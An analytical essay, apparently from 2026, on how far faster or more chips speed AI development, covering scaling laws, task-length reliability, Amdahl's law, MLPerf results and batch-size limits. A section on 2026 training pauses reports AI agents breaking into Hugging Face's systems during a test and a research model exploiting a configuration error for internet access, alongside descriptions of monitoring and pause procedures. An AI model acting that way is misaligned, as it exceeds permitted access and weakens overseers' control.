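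Comparing a new model with the scaling curve is a better test than asking whether progress feels slow. The re-fit predicts that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible error, while the 70-fold jump between earlier generations removes more than half. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and the blogger tmychow extrapolated the curve and found no shortfall. This is one person's analysis of a single model, but it suggests that GPT-4.5 was a smaller step along the curve rather than a drop below it.

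Gwern's distinction doesn't affect the argument about cost, because a company can stay exactly on the curve and still run out of money, electricity or chips.

### Small gains over long tasks

Another reply is that the loss is the wrong measure because it covers one step at a time. Most useful work has many steps, and small improvements at each step add up. Lohn gives the example of multiplying large numbers, where a model that gets most digits right still gets nearly every answer wrong. Its ability therefore seems to appear suddenly once errors become rare.

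Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula. Suppose that a model has the same probability p of getting each step right, and that a single mistake ruins the task. It completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task that it can finish with a success rate of s therefore has

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

steps. With a success rate of 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can manage tasks of about 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, while the tasks have become ten times as long.

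To test this, they gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, it had to add the number for a given word to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink, though the researchers didn't try to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

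The result also shows that the formula is too simple. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted 69 turns, but accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the history, later accuracy dropped further. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't have the problem.

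In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If accuracy per step were constant, GPT-5's result would correspond to about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about 99.95%. Almost any ordinary test would miss that difference, yet Claude 4 Sonnet can do 432 steps and GPT-5 can do five times as many. Models that answered without reasoning first couldn't get past six steps.

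Adding up numbers differs greatly from real work, where a model can often notice and undo a mistake. The researchers describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient. The comparison between companies' models doesn't show what extra compute contributed, because the models also differ in their methods, including the amount of reinforcement learning.

The formula doesn't remove diminishing returns to compute either. When mistakes are rare, a model has to halve its error rate per step to complete tasks twice as long with the same reliability. If that error rate fell as slowly as the reducible error in the re-fit, each doubling of task length would still take about 50 times the compute.

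The measured rate is much better than that. With Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.45, each doubling of the time horizon takes a little under five times the training compute. The developer with the doubled chip would get a horizon about 37% longer from the same increase in compute that barely reduced the loss. Compute still has to grow faster than the horizon, but roughly as the horizon to the power of 2.2, rather than Ord's 20. This may be because per-step errors fall faster than the loss does, or because models are getting better at correcting themselves.

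### The record of plateau claims

For years, people have declared that scaling no longer brings worthwhile gains. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, many researchers scoffed at training a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better scores. Such claims resurfaced in late 2024 with the reports about Orion. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that quotes him, called it premature to declare scaling over. About a year later, Hooker's paper renewed the argument.

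These claims have done badly as predictions of a general slowdown. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the time horizon measured by METR rose from a few hours to the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau.

The narrower claim, that making pretraining larger was no longer the best way to improve a model, has held up much better, as GPT-5 suggests. Sutskever's remark fits this reading, since he added that scaling "the right thing" mattered more than ever. The 2026 results can't refute this claim, because the newer models combine pretraining with much more reinforcement learning. Sumner's prediction that superintelligence may come more slowly than some of its proponents expect is too vague to test with any benchmark.

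The claims about cost have held up best. Lohn saw signs in 2023 that the growth of the largest training runs was slowing, and for final runs he was right for a while, but total spending did not slow down. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This spending is growing about fourfold a year, though it also covers serving customers, so it isn't a measure of training costs.

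## The view that the slowest step sets the pace

Faster chips shorten only the parts of the cycle that consist of computing. Supporters of the third view think that the other parts take up enough of the cycle to limit how much chips can help. They usually rely on Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to describe how much a program gains from extra processors. If a share p of the total time goes to a part of the work that becomes s times faster, then

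speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Suppose a cycle lasts 100 days, half of which is computing, and a developer gets chips that are ten times as fast. The computing shrinks from 50 days to 5 and the rest still takes 50, so the cycle takes 55 days and is about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast chips would leave the other 50 days, so no chip can make this cycle more than twice as fast.

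The benefit also shrinks with each generation of chips. Doubling their speed cuts the cycle from 100 days to 75, a second doubling cuts it to 62.5, and a third to about 56. By then computing takes up only a ninth of the cycle.

| Share of the cycle that is computing | Speed-up with chips 2 times faster | Speed-up with chips 10 times faster | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
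| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The strength of this view depends on p, and there is little evidence about its value. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) states that there is no direct evidence on how far slow processes could hold back AI progress. The paper, which has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report such information.

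Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but developers often use faster chips to do more work rather than finish sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a model of how people work with AI systems, cites Gustafson's law of 1988 as the counterpoint. In the example above, the developer could still spend 50 days on computing but do ten times as much of it. The cycle would still take 100 days, but if all the extra computing went into training, the slope that Whitfill and colleagues estimated implies a time horizon nearly three times as long. Slow steps therefore limit how often a developer can complete a cycle, but the model can still improve more in each one.

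### A faster kernel in Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, a system built by Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results with automatic tests, and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind used it to improve a kernel involved in training its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, and this one multiplies large matrices by dividing the job into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

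Those two numbers are enough to estimate the kernel's share of the training run, although "23% faster" is ambiguous. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov describes the 23% as an improvement in running time. If the running time fell by 23%, the kernel took up about 4.3% of the run (0.01 / 0.23). If the kernel's speed rose by 23% instead, its running time fell by only 18.7%, and its share was about 5.3%. The 1% is presumably rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

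If a kernel accounts for 5% of training time, eliminating that time entirely would make training only about 5% faster. The actual 1% saving would take about seven hours off a 29-day run. That is worth a lot of money on a large cluster, but the model would be ready hardly any sooner.

### Steps that faster chips don't shorten

Some of the slowest steps are in the supply of chips. Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Companies can train models in their existing data centres while they build new ones, so construction doesn't normally add years to a development cycle, but it does limit how much compute is available for the next cycle.

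Collecting data is another slow step. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning can make up for the shortage in mathematics and coding, which turns part of the data problem into a computing problem. In fields such as biology, progress may depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

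Physical tests take time no matter how fast the computers are. Liang gives the example of an AI system that designs a perfect drug in seconds, after which the clinical trials still take years. *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 paper on how to tell when a Manhattan Project-style effort could produce human-level AI, applied the same reasoning to AI development. It argued that if part of the work requires lengthy training in the physical world, that training limits the speed of the whole project, even one with enormous resources.

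Evaluation involves both computing and other work. METR reports that its own process takes one or two weeks, of which about a day is model runs. This gives a rare estimate of p, the share of time spent computing, for one step. That share would be between a fourteenth and a seventh, so infinitely fast chips would make the process only 8–17% faster.

Human decisions may be harder to speed up than any of these. In Liang's model, a task is a long series of decisions, and for some of them the AI system can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct mistakes. In one simulation, switching to a more accurate system that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision by 57%. But a task twice as long still took twice as much human effort.

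Liang acknowledges that this last result follows almost automatically from the model's assumptions that a constant share of decisions needs human input and that each one takes a fixed amount of effort. The model shows how human judgement could become the slow step, but it isn't evidence of how large that step is in AI research.

### The training pauses of 2026

Safety work held up training at OpenAI for several weeks in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August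 but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

Faster chips would have done little to end these delays. Engineers had to isolate the systems that run code written by AI models, restrict those systems' internet access and decide, one workload at a time, what could safely restart. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

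Some safety work benefits from better hardware. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors, so chips that are 20% faster would roughly cover the extra compute. The human part of the system does not benefit in the same way. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

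In August, Anthropic saw no need for such a pause, saying its safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In November, however, it delayed pretraining of its next model until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, which he called substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

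Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model can help develop its successors, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Faster chips cannot shorten a wait that a company sets in days. If all other work stopped during a 90-day wait, the 100-day cycle would grow to 190 days, and chips ten times faster would speed it up by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.8. The real effect should be much smaller, because people and older models can work on the successor during the wait.

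### More chips and faster chips

Research done entirely on computers also involves waiting. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell begins by contrasting production with research. A factory with twice as many workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by duplicating what it already does. But two research teams that do the same work make the same discovery, and the second copy is nearly worthless. Extra resources speed up research only if researchers can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

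Trammell imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. Productivity won't double in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the project, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. A simulator can therefore speed up research even if it runs no faster than real time, as long as many copies run side by side.

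AI experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. During training, for example, each adjustment to the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. An experiment with 100,000 adjustments that take one second each lasts about 28 hours. With ten times as many chips, researchers could run ten such experiments side by side and have all the results after 28 hours. But five experiments that each depend on the result of the last would still take almost six days. Chips twice as fast would cut this to less than three days.

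Trammell concludes that more computing power allows more streams of experiments, but that only technical advances, such as faster chips, shorten each stream. This is slightly too strong, because extra chips can also shorten a single training run, up to a point. The distinction still matters because most of the recent growth in compute has come from adding chips. By Trammell's argument, a sequence of experiments has sped up by less than total compute has grown.

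Researchers can't run every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Researchers therefore have to use earlier results to choose what to try next. They also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, which becomes harder as their number grows. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and experiment records directly.

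Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for everything that helps people or AI systems divide up research and combine the results. In his model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the resources for research or the technology for using them at the same time. He then considers what would happen if AI systems took over research and their number grew very quickly:

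- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research resources grow, progress accelerates just as it would in the usual models, which have no such limit.
- If it improves more slowly than research resources grow, but faster than the technology that the research is improving, there is still an explosion of progress, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

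Trammell thinks that automating research will probably still produce an explosion. He objects to how confidently people predict one, and especially its timing, from past growth rates. He also thinks that a shortage of research resources has usually been the tighter limit, so his argument is mainly about a future in which those resources grow extremely fast. It gives only limited support to the claim that serial steps already set the pace.

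Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

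### Whether the slow share is fixed

Critics of this view reply that Amdahl's law treats p as a constant, but developers can change it by skipping some slow steps. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, but that developers can repeatedly improve the same model with further training instead of starting again. They consider it unclear how far this can go.

Slow steps can also overlap with other work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI was preparing its next model, Astra, for release at the time, and some of the large runs it held back were for future versions of Astra. A two-week pause in one part of the company therefore doesn't necessarily delay the next model by two weeks.

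Developers can redesign other steps. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. This may matter more to the pace of research than the 1% saving in training time. The approach worked because a computer could measure whether each new version was faster. In Liang's model, automatic checking also reduces the share of work that needs people, as would AI systems that learn while they work on a task. Automatic checking is easier to arrange for code and mathematical proofs than for decisions about research strategy.

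Some AI researchers think compute itself could limit progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what could hold back progress towards AI systems that do research on their own. Of the 16 interviews that covered such limits, compute came up in 11 and data in 5. One interviewee called human time a "massive binding constraint" today, but expected that constraint to disappear as models take over more of the work. These are opinions from a small sample and don't measure p.

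There is also some evidence that progress has sped up despite slow steps. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that METR's researchers attributed much of this speedup to help from AI. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic's cycles became shorter, since each cycle could have brought a larger improvement, and it is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to specify.

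Even if developers can reduce the slow share, doing so may get harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits Trammell with the point that a growing population of AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each task would be harder to divide than the last. Safety measures may also lengthen the cycle. Amodei has said Anthropic may extend its 14-day wait.

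## How far more and faster chips shorten a training run

Pretraining consists almost entirely of computing, so better hardware should shorten it more than any other step in the cycle. A developer can spread the run over more chips or use faster ones. In the equation for wall-clock time, doubling the number of chips has the same effect as doubling their speed, as long as utilisation stays the same. In practice, utilisation tends to fall as the number of chips grows and can also fall when the chips get faster.

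### How chips share the work

A single chip from the running example would need about 800 years for the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so training software has to divide the work among many chips. Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software calculates how to change every parameter to reduce the error on that batch. These proposed changes are called the gradient. The software then adjusts the parameters and starts the next step.

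Epoch AI describes four ways to divide a step:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch, and the copies combine their gradients before each adjustment.
- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the network on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.
- Tensor parallelism cuts up the matrices inside each layer, so the chips have to combine results after every one or two multiplications.
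- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and it puts the different "experts" on different chips and sends each token to the ones it needs.

Developers usually combine several methods, because each method needs more communication as it divides the work more ways. Falcon-180B's developers, for example, divided the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways, using 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips.

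Adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic per step, but the data it has to move doesn't shrink as quickly. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations, while reading them and writing the result moves about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. If the pieces get small enough, the chip spends more time moving numbers than calculating with them. The same happens with data sent between chips, which travels over connections slower than a chip's own memory.

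Software can hide some of the communication time by moving data while the chip calculates. Nvidia reports that it hid nearly all the communication between experts in one large mixture-of-experts model this way, which improved performance by 8%. This works only when the chip has enough calculation to do while the data moves.

### What happens when companies add chips

The best public evidence comes from MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks that the industry consortium MLCommons runs. Companies enter their own systems, and each test measures the wall-clock time a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Under the rules in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, they repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. The averages for language models are still uncertain by very roughly 5%.

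In June 2026, version 6.0 added a test based on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Version 6.1 followed in November. The table shows how many minutes the test took on four kinds of chip: Nvidia's GB200, its faster GB300 (which trained Beam), its new Rubin generation, and Google's Ironwood TPU.

| Chips | GB200, June | GB300, June | GB300, November | Ironwood, November | Rubin, November |
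|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | – | – | 31.96 | – | 16.12 |
| 512 | 27.61 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,024 | – | – | 8.03 | – | 4.14 |
| 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | – | 5.03 | – |
| 4,096 | 4.83 | 3.09 | – | 2.62 | – |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | 1.53 | 1.70 | – |
| 10,240 | – | – | 1.38 | – | – |

The GB200 times come from the German technology site Hardwareluxx, which labels them as seconds, but they are minutes. The same article gives 5.535, 3.092 and 2.021 "seconds" for the GB300, while the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran those tests, gives 5.54, 3.09 and 2.02 minutes in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). Of the November results, the Rubin times and those of the largest clusters come from Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, and the time for 256 GB300 chips comes from Google. The two smaller Ironwood results and the GB300 result on 1,024 chips come from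 a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*.

With 16 times as many GB200 chips (8,192 instead of 512), the test ran 8.3 times as fast. That is a scaling efficiency of 52% (8.3 divided by 16), so the larger cluster used almost twice as much chip time to reach the same result. Efficiency fell as the cluster grew. Going from 512 to 2,048 chips sped up the test by a factor of 3.5, doubling to 4,096 by a further factor of 1.6, and doubling again to 8,192 by only 1.4.

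Other chips show a similar pattern. Doubling from 4,096 to 8,192 chips made training about 1.5 times as fast on both the GB300 and Ironwood. On smaller clusters, speed rises almost in proportion to the number of chips. Google reports 96% efficiency for Ironwood up to 4,096 chips, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports about 97% for Rubin between 256 and 1,024 chips. Efficiency also depends on more than cluster size, since Cisco reports only 76–80% when it doubled the number of chips for language models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

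These numbers somewhat understate how efficiently developers use big clusters, because the MLPerf comparison keeps the model the same as the cluster grows, leaving each chip with less to do. When a developer uses a bigger cluster to train a bigger model, each chip has more work than it would with the same model, and efficiency should fall less. The MLPerf comparison is still the right one for estimating how much sooner the same run would finish.

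### Minutes instead of weeks

A two-minute result covers only what MLCommons (2026) calls a small slice of full training. The test starts with a model that has already been trained and continues training it until its loss on new text falls to 3.6. CoreWeave's fastest June run used about 276 chip-hours. Beam's pretraining used about 3.2 million on the same type of chip, more than 10,000 times as many.

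The head start makes the test more realistic in one way. Early in training, a mixture-of-experts model sends too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. Without the head start, this imbalance would have lasted for about half the test, though it would be a tiny part of a real run. But a test of a few minutes shows little about the interruptions and restarts that delayed Beam by days.

Tuning can also speed up a short test much more than a real training run. Hewlett Packard Enterprise trained another model, Llama 3.1 405B, on a single rack of GB300 chips, and the first attempt took 475 minutes. Training usually begins with a warm-up, a series of steps in which the adjustments to the model gradually get bigger. Shortening the warm-up cut the time to 158 minutes, and using smaller batches as well cut it to 50. The company entered these results in MLPerf's Open division, which allows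 more changes than the Closed division, where companies compare hardware. A real run is unlikely to become ten times faster this way, because the warm-up is usually only a small part of it.

Companies also spend months rewriting their software for these tests. On 8,192 GB300 chips, the DeepSeek-V3 time fell from 2.02 minutes in June to 1.53 in November, a 32% gain in speed. Hardwareluxx puts the gains from software tuning on Nvidia hardware at 20–85%, depending on the test. Some of these improvements will carry over to real training. But comparing an old result on an old chip with a new result on a new chip is misleading, because part of the difference comes from better software.

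### What happens when the chips get faster

A fairer comparison uses the same number of chips in the same round of tests. Nvidia (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin chips trained DeepSeek-V3 twice as fast as 1,024 GB300 chips. On the other six tests, which used 64 to 128 chips, Rubin was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

The same hardware upgrade can evidently speed up training by quite different amounts on different models. CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Rubin chips in 17.65 minutes, which it says was 2.7 times as fast as its own result on the older GB200. On the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 72 chips took 7.16 minutes with Rubin and 13.70 with GB200, so Rubin was only 1.9 times as fast. CoreWeave sells access to these chips, and MLCommons has not verified the speed-up figures, although CoreWeave's DeepSeek-V3 time on Rubin is close to Nvidia's own 16.12 minutes.

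A new generation's advantage can also change with the size of the cluster. In the June results, the GB300 was 1.4 times as fast as the GB200 on 2,048 chips and almost 1.7 times as fast on 8,192. The increase may be partly due to differences between companies' networks and software, but it is some evidence that a better system can keep or increase its lead as the cluster grows. Rubin's largest entry had only 1,024 chips, so we can't tell from these results whether its advantage holds at 10,000.

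### Shorter numbers

Some of the speed of newer chips comes from less precise arithmetic. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Chips can do more calculations per second with shorter numbers, and they have less data to move.

For the June tests, Nvidia switched the calculations in DeepSeek-V3's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, from 16 to 8 bits. On a different test, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, reported a 3.5-fold gain between its first entry, which used an older chip and 8-bit numbers, and its June entry, which used a newer chip and 4-bit numbers. The gain therefore combines the effects of better hardware and lower precision, which are hard to separate. *MLPerf 6.0训练榜单公布* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, attributes the GB300's lead over the GB200 to 4-bit arithmetic, more memory and a higher power limit,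 so better engineering of the same calculation doesn't explain all of that lead either.

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format, so comparing a new chip's 4-bit peak with an old chip's 8-bit peak exaggerates the improvement. Utilisation can also look worse than it is if a developer uses the 4-bit peak in the equation but does much of the training in 8 or 16 bits.

Rounding errors can stop the model from learning properly. Companies are still experimenting with ways to avoid this, and MLCommons (2026) notes that the June entries used several different 4-bit recipes. Every entry has to reach the required quality, so the recipes work for the length of the test, but they might not work over two months, when small errors have far longer to build up. This source of speed is also running out, because going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings and two more would leave a single bit.

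### Critical batch size

A developer can also use extra chips to process a bigger batch of text in each step. Each chip then has as much work as before, and training takes fewer steps if the model learns more from the bigger batch, though this benefit shrinks as batches grow.

A batch is a sample of all the text the model could learn from, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the best direction to change the parameters in. When the batch is small, doubling it makes the estimate much better and nearly halves the number of steps the model needs. When the batch is very large, the estimate is already good, and adding more text hardly changes it. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which training moves from the first case to the second.

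McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a simple formula for this in 2018:

number of steps = S × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and S is the minimum number of steps, which the run would approach with infinitely large batches. At the critical batch size, the run takes twice this minimum. The total amount of text is the number of steps multiplied by B, so larger batches always need more text, and therefore more compute, to reach the same result.

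Suppose the 29-day run on 10,000 chips has 500,000 steps of five seconds each, and its batch is a quarter of the critical size. The formula then gives a minimum of 100,000 steps. If the developer adds chips and enlarges the batch in proportion, each step still takes about five seconds, even with perfect communication.

| Chips | Batch relative to critical size | Steps | Duration | Compute relative to the original run |
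|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1/4 | 500,000 | 29 days | 1 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 11.6 days | 1.6 |
| 160,000 | 4 | 125,000 | 7.2 days | 4 |
| 640,000 | 16 | 106,250 | 6.1 days | 13.6 |

Quadrupling the number of chips makes the run 2.5 times as fast, and quadrupling it again adds only another factor of 1.6. However many chips are used, the run would take at least 5.8 days, the time needed for 100,000 steps of five seconds each. Chips twice as fast would cut each of those steps to 2.5 seconds and halve every duration in the table, including that minimum, without using more text.

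The critical batch size isn't the same for every run. Epoch AI cites McCandlish and colleagues' observation that it grows as the model gets better, because the useful signal in each example becomes weaker relative to the noise. A newer measurement, by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, links it to the amount of training text, D, with both in tokens:

B_crit = 17.75 × D^0.47

Training on ten times as much text raises the critical batch size by a factor of about three. A developer who enlarges the batch at that rate still needs about 3.4 times as many steps, which must happen one after another. For the 23.8 trillion tokens in Beam's pretraining, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 34 million tokens, though this extrapolates far beyond the small models that researchers can afford to train repeatedly.

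Developers already use batches of this size. Epoch AI puts the batch size for GPT-3 and Falcon-180B at about 4 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's batches grew during training to 15,360 sequences, or about 63 million tokens at 4,096 tokens each. MLCommons made that batch size the minimum for its test, partly to match real training. If Zhang and colleagues' formula holds for models this large, bigger batches would not shorten such runs much further.

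### Where adding chips stops working

The developer can instead keep the batch the same size and divide each step more finely, for example with more tensor parallelism, so that the step takes less than five seconds. In research that Epoch AI summarises, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated how far this can go and found two limits for a run of at most three months.

The first is a loss of efficiency. Above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, so larger runs leave more and more of the hardware idle. This limit is 2,000 times the compute of the running example and corresponds to a conventional model with about 15 trillion parameters. As of 2024, the largest known run had used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI expected developers to reach the limit in about three years if training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year. That 400-fold increase would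 take closer to four years at that rate, and longer if final runs grow as slowly as they did just after GPT-4.

The second limit, at around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, comes from latency. Even a tiny message takes some time to travel from one chip to another. If the developer has divided every matrix, chips have to exchange results after each multiplication. With two multiplications per layer, on the way forward through the network and again on the way back, a step needs at least

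minimum time per step = 4 × number of layers × latency

Epoch AI assumes 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, so each training step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. A three-month run can therefore fit at most about 1.8 billion steps, however many chips it uses. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with roughly 400 trillion parameters.

The 29-day run is far from this limit. If latency were the only constraint, its 500,000 steps would take 36 minutes with the same number of layers. For today's runs, other limits on moving data and the critical batch size matter much more.

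Both limits depend on training methods and hardware. Bigger batches are the most promising way to raise them, because they give each chip more work between exchanges and reduce the number of steps. The 2 × 10²⁸ estimate assumes that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. If it grows as fast as Zhang and colleagues estimate, utilisation wouldn't start falling until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The first limit is a rough guide at best, since one uncertain measurement can change it about 150-fold.

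Networks with fewer layers would also help, as would lower latency. According to the formula, cutting latency to a tenth would allow developers to train a model ten times as large, using 100 times the compute because a larger model also needs more text. But latency has improved more slowly than any other important aspect of chip performance since 2017. Developers could also save steps by training the model on less text, but it would then be worse than the best model they could train with the same compute.

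Better hardware can even lower the first limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 chip reaches it in smaller runs than the older A100, because the H100 improved arithmetic speed more than memory and connection speed. Raising the limit even tenfold would require faster memory, more network capacity and lower latency together.

### The doubled chip

If the new chip's memory and connections are also twice as fast, the 29-day run should take about 14.5 days. Rubin came close to doubling training speed on MLPerf's DeepSeek-V3 test, but with 1,024 chips instead of 10,000. If training were only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, as on MLPerf's other tests, the run would take 18 to 21 days.

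The saving is also smaller if only the arithmetic speeds up. Suppose the chips spend four seconds of each five-second step on calculation and one on communication that the software can't hide. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic cuts the step to three seconds and the run to 17 days. Doubling it again cuts the run to 12 days, whereas a chip four times as fast in every respect would finish in about seven. Faster arithmetic also leaves less time in which to hide communication, so the actual saving could be a little smaller.

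Buying 10,000 more of the old chips would probably help less. In the MLPerf results, doubling from 4,096 to 8,192 chips made training 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. The same speedup would shorten the example run to 19 or 20 days. A larger batch would keep the extra chips busier, but the example run would then need more text to reach the same result.

Interruptions like Beam's are another reason to prefer faster chips. If faster chips fail as often as slower ones, a run that takes half as long on the same number of chips has half as many interruptions. Doubling the number of chips doesn't reduce interruptions, because the cluster breaks down twice as often, and each restart still stops the whole run.

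## How long a training run should last

Faster chips finish a given amount of training sooner, but the developer still has to choose how much training to do by deciding when to start the run and when to stop it. Waiting to start gives the developer better chips and methods, while training for too long ties up a cluster that could be used for more useful work.

### When to start

A long computation can finish sooner if it starts later on faster hardware. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking 1999 paper by the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, assumes that the computing power a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months. At that rate, someone with a 41-month calculation can wait a year, buy a faster computer and finish three months earlier than by starting at once. Waiting doesn't help if the calculation would take less than 26 months.

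Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, a report for Epoch AI, applied similar reasoning to AI. Their developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, buys chips at time S and trains on them until the deadline. If H(S) is the computing speed that a dollar buys at time S, then each dollar provides

compute by the deadline = H(S) × (T − S)

Waiting raises the first factor and lowers the second. Suppose H grows exponentially at a rate g. The derivative with respect to S is H(S) × (g × (T − S) − 1), which is zero when the length of the run, L, is

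L = T − S = 1 ÷ g

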